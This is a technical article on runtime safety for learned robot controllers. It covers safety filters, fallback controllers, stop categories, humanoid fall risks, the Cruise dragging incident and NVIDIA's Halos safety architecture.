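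Agarwal ran 624 simulations in each of six conditions. The hazard stood still in one condition and moved at 5 centimetres a second in the other five. A run counted as a collision if the hazard ended up more than a millimetre from where it should have been.

| | π0.5 alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Contact between robot and hazard, in runs counted as collisions | 53.9% | 13.2% |
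| Task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Task completed without collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |

A small real robot arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

The filter takes little compute. On a laptop processor, the filter computes a correction in about 2 milliseconds on the CPU, and the tracker updates in 3. A shortened version of the policy takes 177 milliseconds per call on the built-in GPU. For each chunk of ten actions, the filter and tracker together use about 6 per cent as much energy as the policy.

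More than a quarter of the filtered runs still ended in a collision, and better perception would not remove most of these collisions. In the condition where the hazard moved 30 centimetres away, the collision rate was 22.4 per cent with camera-based tracking and 18.4 per cent when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and movement from the simulator. The elbow and upper arm have no ellipsoids, and the filter only approximates how each part of the arm will move. The inequality also leaves out the hazard's own speed. A hazard approaching at 5 centimetres a second would, by calculation, push half a centimetre into the protected zone before the arm retreated at the same speed.

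The optimisation may also have no solution, for instance when avoiding the hazard with the wrist would push the forearm into it. In that case, the software executes the policy's original command, whereas a Simplex design would switch to a fallback controller. Agarwal doesn't claim a guarantee for the complete system and treats the lower collision rate as an experimental result.

### Hazards that appear later

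The filter protects only the object it identified before the run. If somebody puts a hot pan next to the arm halfway through, the filter has no ellipsoid for the pan and won't stop the arm from hitting it.

Repeating the identification during the run is difficult. Naming the hazard takes 1.15 seconds and detecting its position takes another 0.46, long enough in total for a person to walk 2.6 metres. Both steps also compete with the policy for the GPU. Agarwal tried repeating only the detection step at regular intervals. With a moving hazard, collisions stayed at 30 per cent, the same as when the filter assumed that the hazard had never moved. The software accepted a new position only if it was within 5 centimetres of the last accepted one. This was meant to prevent it from switching to a different object, but it also excluded many correct updates. When the hazard stood still, repeated detection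 increased collisions by 9 percentage points because the fitted shape kept changing.

The rover avoids this problem because its safety side treats every solid surface in its path as a hazard. An arm cannot do the same because it has to touch objects to do its task.

A compromise is to treat everything as a hazard except the object named in the task. The robot then needs to recognise only that object, and it can protect any new object as soon as a depth camera measures it. Exempting the wrong object is still a problem. In 6 of 624 runs, Agarwal's system protected the wrong object because the vision-language model had misnamed it. In a cluttered cupboard, protecting so many objects could also leave the arm with no permitted movement.

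### An alarm with a fallback already planned

An alarm helps only if the robot has a workable fallback when the alarm goes off. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone, 2023) builds this requirement into predictive control, in which a robot repeatedly plans a short series of commands, carries out the first and plans again. The controller continues the task using learned perception, but only in ways that keep a fallback plan feasible. The fallback plan does not use the learned perception. For the delivery cart, it might be to brake in a straight line using only the wheel sensors.

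The main plan tolerates perception errors up to a fixed size. A monitor, with a threshold set by conformal prediction, raises an alarm when the error is probably larger. The alarm therefore indicates that perception is probably no longer accurate enough for the plan, not merely that an image looks unusual. In tests on a simulated aircraft taxiing on the ground, certifying the method for new conditions took far fewer examples than retraining the perception network would have needed.

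Sometimes the best fallback depends on what has gone wrong. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha and colleagues combine a fast detector with a slower reasoner. The detector uses a language model to turn a description of the scene into a list of numbers, then compares that list with the lists for ordinary scenes. If the scene is unusual enough, a larger language model determines whether it is dangerous and which fallback to use. While the larger model runs, the controller keeps all the fallbacks feasible.

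Suppose the cart can either stop in the corridor or pull into a bay 2.5 metres ahead, and the reasoner takes two seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart would pass the bay before the answer came. If it slows to 1 metre per second as soon as the detector fires, it can still stop before the bay when the answer arrives. This works only if the reasoner meets its time limit. A hot processor that doubles the reasoning time could leave the cart with only one option.

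Neither method helps if the monitor misses the failure.

### Wrong measurements and wrong models

The main objection to all these methods is that their guarantees hold only if the robot's measurements and its model of the world are correct. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

The cart can hit the wall even when the decision rule works as designed. With ten checks a second, the fallback takes over at a measured distance of 0.71 metres. If the sensor reads 30 centimetres too far, the wall is really 0.41 metres away, and the cart hits it at about 0.8 metres per second. If the measurement is correct but a wet floor halves the braking, the cart hits the wall at 0.9 metres per second.

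Designers can add error margins. If the distance may be wrong by 10 centimetres and braking may be only half as strong as normal, the fallback has to take over at 1.38 metres, almost twice the original distance. The proof then covers every error within those bounds, but someone has to justify the bounds, and the robot has less freedom to move.

Musau and colleagues measured this loss. With no allowance for errors in the model of the car, the learned controller drove 80 per cent of the time. With an allowance of 30 per cent in each parameter, it drove 45 per cent of the time. When the allowance was 45 per cent and the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the learned controller drove less than 2 per cent of the time, so the fallback was in control almost all of the time.

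Independent sensors, such as the laser scanner on the rover's safety side, are another option, although they may share a weakness with the camera. They also can't correct a bad model of future behaviour. Musau and colleagues assume that other cars keep their speed and direction for the next second, but a person can turn around in much less than a second.

These replies work best for stopping distances, because engineers can measure a cart's braking on wet and dry floors and bound the error of a distance sensor. It is much harder to bound the error of a network that decides which object on a table is a hazard.

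### The cost of needless switching

Musau and colleagues note that a decision rule that always uses the fallback controller is easy to make safe. But the robot would then gain nothing from its learned policy, so the rule also has to avoid switching unnecessarily.

Needless interventions can take a lot of time. In the Neural Simplex runs where the fallback took over, it drove for about 16 seconds on average, slightly longer than an average run of the policy alone. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered the small zones acceptable because the neural network normally drives at no more than 1 metre per second.

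Filters interrupt less, but they too can keep the robot from completing its task. Agarwal's filter changed about a quarter of all commands. In the tests with still objects, it raised the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task from 1.5 to 21.9 per cent. Many of these runs would otherwise have ended in a collision, so the failures were often the better outcome. They happen partly because the policy receives no information about the corrections until its next call, so it may keep commanding motion towards a path that the filter has blocked.

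An unnecessary stop may be harmless for a cart in an empty corridor but dangerous for a robot that can't simply stop. Designers can make the robot easier to recover, which reduces the number of stops without weakening the rule. Lowering the speed has the largest effect because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At half its top speed, the cart can come within 0.22 metres of the wall before the fallback has to take over, compared with 0.71 metres at top speed.

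## Whether the robot has a safe state

Engineers call a condition a safe state if the robot can reach it and stay in it without endangering anyone. The delivery cart has an easy one, because it can park with its brakes on. Some robots can reach such a condition but can't stay in it indefinitely. A drone, for example, can hover only as long as its battery lasts.

The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which are unrelated to the Category 3 and 4 systems of ISO 13849:

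- In a category 0 stop, the safety system cuts the power to the motors at once.
- In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest under control, and then the power goes off.
- In a category 2 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest and the power stays on.

A category 0 stop needs only a working switch and, on most machines, brakes that clamp without power. A category 1 stop also needs motors, sensors and a controller until the machine is at rest, and a category 2 stop may need them for as long as the machine stays stopped. A category 0 stop is therefore the most reliable for a machine that is harmless without power.

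### Five robots and three ways to stop

| Robot | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled cart in an empty aisle | stops hard and stays put | stops smoothly and stays put | the same, but drains the battery |
| Arm holding a pan of hot oil | joints lock, oil may spill | keeps the oil in the pan if the gripper locks without power | holds the pan level while the power lasts |
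| Drone over people | falls | safe only if it lands clear of them first | hovers until the battery runs low |
| Walking humanoid | falls | safe only if it sits down first | stands while its balance control works |
| Vehicle on a railway crossing | blocks the tracks | blocks the tracks | blocks the tracks but can still drive off |

The cart needs no camera, network or computer to stay safe, only brakes with springs that clamp when the power fails.

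Robot arms often have similar brakes in their joints, but a hard stop tilts the surface of the oil in the pan. In a steady deceleration, the slope equals the deceleration divided by gravitational acceleration. In a pan 28 centimetres across, braking at 2 metres per second squared raises the oil by about 3 centimetres at the rim. Braking at 10 metres per second squared would raise it by 14 centimetres, enough to spill. A gentle stop needs only joint sensors and motor control, so it works without cameras. Putting the pan down is harder, because the robot has to find a clear, heat-proof surface with the same perception that may have just failed.

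A drone that loses power 10 metres up hits the ground after 1.4 seconds at 14 metres per second. To hover, it needs a motion sensor, a flight controller and a position reference such as a camera or satellite signals. If it had only the motion sensor, a constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared would make it drift 2.5 metres in ten seconds. A wrong position reference can be worse than none, as in the sixth flight of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity. Landing also requires a height sensor and ground free of people, so the operator should plan landing sites before the flight.

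The vehicle on the crossing should usually keep going. At 1.5 metres per second it needs 6.7 seconds to clear a 10-metre crossing, with working motors and steering and a clear exit throughout. If it steers by wheel sensors alone, a heading error of 2 degrees puts it 35 centimetres off course at the far side. It is better to decide before the crossing, and to enter only if the exit is clear and the fallback controller could finish the crossing. This applies the Simplex switching rule to a place where stopping is dangerous.

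### Why balancing robots fall

A statically stable robot stays upright when its power goes off, but a dynamically stable one needs constant balance control, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3 (quoted in ZDNet Korea). In the earlier pendulum example, a humanoid that is 2 degrees off balance when it loses power leans 20 degrees after 0.9 seconds.

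Digit 5, Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If it toppled, it could hit anyone within about 1.8 metres, or further away with its arms stretched out. If its centre of mass fell from a height of 0.9 metres, the fall would release about 1,100 joules, as much energy as dropping a 23-kilogram box, the heaviest load Digit 5 lifts, from five metres.

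Agility learned early that a protective device can make a humanoid fall. Its third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added an external safety controller, but Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* recounts that the robot fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility therefore put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to rest before cutting the power. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller's safety functions meet PL d.

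A PL d controller can trigger a stop very reliably, but the legs still have to carry it out. To sit down, a humanoid needs tilt and joint sensors, leg motors, power and a balance controller that works until the body reaches the floor. China's first national humanoid standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027, set speed requirements for this control. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), body sensors must update at least 200 times a second, and the computer must calculate whole-body movements within 20 milliseconds. Joint controllers should complete each cycle within one millisecond.

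A robot can easily store the energy it needs to sit down. Drawing one kilowatt for two seconds uses about half a watt-hour, and the battery of NVIDIA's reference humanoid holds 972 watt-hours. But a fault in the main battery, computer or leg motors can both cause the emergency and prevent the robot from sitting down. A backup supply and a separate balance controller would remove the first two of these common causes, but a seized knee could still prevent it from sitting. False alarms add to the risk because the robot could fall each time it tries to sit down unnecessarily.

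If a joint such as a knee stops responding, the 80-kilogram 4NE1 robot from the German company Neura Robotics first tries to regain its balance, founder David Reger says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This would keep the fall close to the robot's feet, but could still endanger a hand or a child next to them. The robot also has to detect the fault and bend its remaining joints in the right order within about a second, and Reger gave no test results.

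Other developers avoid the problem by using wheels. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the same reporter that the robot will not fall. Whether it does depends on how hard it brakes and what it carries. If the centre of mass is 40 centimetres high and 30 centimetres behind the front wheels, the robot starts to tip at a deceleration of 7.4 metres per second squared. If a load held high raises the centre of mass to one metre, the limit drops to 2.9. A robot that stays below this limit has a safe state that needs no balance control, but it cannot climb stairs or high steps.

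### A standard expected in 2028

The proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by BSI, explains why balancing robots need their own standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobile robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO approved the work in May 2025. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and that publication is planned for around May 2028. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and also gives a three-year timeline. By mid-2026 the project had reached the committee-draft stage, when ISO asks members of the responsible committee for comments. A wider round of comments and voting comes next, then final approval. DIN, the German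 standards body, opened a project for a German and European edition in March 2026.

The draft covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes robots in homes and hospitals, flying robots, and robots that a person steers continuously. A second part will cover installing the robots at a particular site. Novanta writes that the group wants to define safety outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers, so the standard probably won't specify whether a humanoid should sit, kneel or collapse.

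Some products will arrive before the planned publication date. Agility expects Digit 5 to be generally available several months earlier, by the end of 2027.

### The wrong fallback after a collision

A robot may have a good fallback for each situation and still do harm if it misjudges which situation it is in. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 miles per hour (3.4 metres per second).

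In January 2024, Cruise and General Motors released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had investigated for their boards, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car had detected the collision but wrongly located the woman at its side instead of in front. The car therefore classified the collision as a side impact, for which its fallback was to pull over. If it had classified the collision correctly, it would have made an emergency stop.

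Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. It makes sense after a scrape on a busy road, where a stationary car can cause another crash, but the Cruise car was relying on a diagnosis it could not independently check. Because moving by mistake can kill someone, while staying put by mistake usually just blocks traffic, a vehicle that has made contact with an unidentified object should stay where it is until another sensor or a person confirms that the way is clear, unless it is somewhere like a railway crossing. Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after collisions of this kind.

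The case is evidence about how to choose a fallback. The car's computer was far more powerful than the low-power hardware on most robots, which suggests that more computing power would not by itself prevent such a mistake.

### Graded fallbacks

Many alarms require less than a full stop. A humanoid could respond in the following ways, where the walking speed is the limit that China's new standards recommend near people.

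| Response | What the robot still needs |
|---|---|
| Slow to 0.5 m/s | balance control, route planning and a person detector |
| Stand still | balance control |
| Step back | balance control and a sensor that covers the ground behind |
| Sit down, then cut the power | balance control for a second or two and a clear patch of floor |
| Cut the power at once | a switch, and nobody within reach of the fall |

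Stepping back requires more working parts than standing still, although it looks like the stronger response. A robot that has lost its rear camera should not step back. The controller should therefore check which parts still work and choose a response that needs only those, rather than going down the list in a fixed order.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose a framework with a fixed order. A VLA model and other planners propose 16 action chunks, and a learned world model predicts the progress and risk of each one and ranks them. A conventional program, the shield, rejects every chunk that fails any of eight checks, including whether the robot could still brake safely afterwards. The robot then starts the best-ranked chunk that remains. If the shield rejects them all, the robot goes through four steps until one succeeds:

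1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance.
2. Back up to the last state in which the shield allowed an action.
3. Generate more candidates over a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a human operator to take over.

The framework also has a fallback for late predictions. Ranking takes a median of 590 milliseconds on a Jetson AGX Orin and 165 on a desktop graphics card that the robot reaches over a network. If the latest ranking is more than 300 milliseconds old or the connection drops, the robot continues with unranked proposed actions that pass the shield. The shield always runs on the robot and takes 14 milliseconds.

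Zhong and colleagues tested the framework with a simulated arm, with 600 runs per configuration. The policy alone collided in 18 per cent of runs, the policy with the shield in 4 per cent, and the complete framework in 3 per cent. The policy with the shield is the closest to what the robot falls back to when predictions are late. It completed 55 per cent of the tasks, compared with 62 per cent for the complete framework, and got stuck in 17 per cent instead of 9. Without the predictions, the arm was therefore somewhat less useful but little or no less safe.

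The team did not report testing the switch between these modes during a run, and it did not use a real robot. An arm bolted to a table can nearly always stop safely, but a legged robot may not have a braking manoeuvre that engineers can verify for every state. The whole sequence starts with such a manoeuvre.

Late predictions may also be more common than the paper suggests. It reports that 0.4 per cent of the networked decisions exceeded the 300-millisecond limit, but also that the slowest 1 per cent took 310 milliseconds or more. If the second figure is right, at least 1 per cent exceeded the limit, or about one decision every 17 seconds at the median speed. A robot would enter the simpler mode so often that developers should test that mode as part of normal operation.

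### Separate safety processors and outside cameras

In June 2026, NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer, the IGX Thor, with safety software. NVIDIA says the computer has a separate safety processor with its own power, clock and connections, so a crash on the main processors should not stop the safety processor. NVIDIA describes this processor as capable of SIL 3, but that rating does not cover the sensors, software and motors that a complete safety function also depends on. The safety and main processors share a module, so overheating could affect both, although NVIDIA lists temperature and voltage monitors among the safeguards.

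Halos can also use cameras mounted in the building. Software combines their views to locate people and vehicles, and discards reports that arrive too late. The safety processor can then slow or stop a robot. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and out-of-distribution images. If it raises an alarm, the system falls back to the robot's own safety sensors.

NVIDIA's main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors often wrongly detect the trailer walls and cargo as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. When the building's cameras show that nobody is in the loading area, the system mutes the onboard safety functions until someone enters. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

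Outside cameras can help when a robot's own view is blocked. But muting a forklift's own sensors makes the cameras' person detector part of the safety function, and a monitor for unusual images helps little when that detector misses an ordinary worker in good light. Suppose workers enter the area 50 times a day while the forklift's sensors are muted, and the cameras miss one entry in 1,000. An undetected worker would be near an unprotected forklift about once every 20 days. A system that used the outside cameras only to trigger additional stops would not create this risk.

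Agility was the first company to adopt Halos, and it uses the IGX Thor to detect people near Digit 5. It unveiled the robot on 15 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Earlier Digits worked behind barriers. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, explained that mobile robots usually keep away from everything and stop if a person comes too close, which doesn't suit a robot that has to touch things. Agility's goal is "cooperative safety", in which people and robots share a space but do not handle the same object at the same time.

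According to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026), Digit 5 freezes to let a person pass, backs away to avoid a collision, or crouches if somebody is very close. techAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers the robot's responses when people get too close. Crouching lowers the centre of mass, which reduces the energy of a fall, but a falling robot could still hit a person who is that close. If the robot took two seconds to sit down and somebody kept walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it would have to start when they were 5 metres away to be seated before they came within 1.8 metres. A robot that followed this rule in a busy warehouse might spend much of its time seated.

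InfoCity reports that Agility's robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in warehouses and factories. Even if they had no dangerous failures in that time, the 95 per cent upper bound on the dangerous failure rate would be one in about 22,000 hours, far above the PL d limit of one in a million hours. Those hours are also weak evidence of how safely the robots would share a floor with people, because they worked behind barriers and Digit 5 has a new detection system. Agility writes that developers should measure how often their detection models fail and keep checking them after deployment, but neither its account nor NVIDIA's gives a rate of missed people or failed stops.
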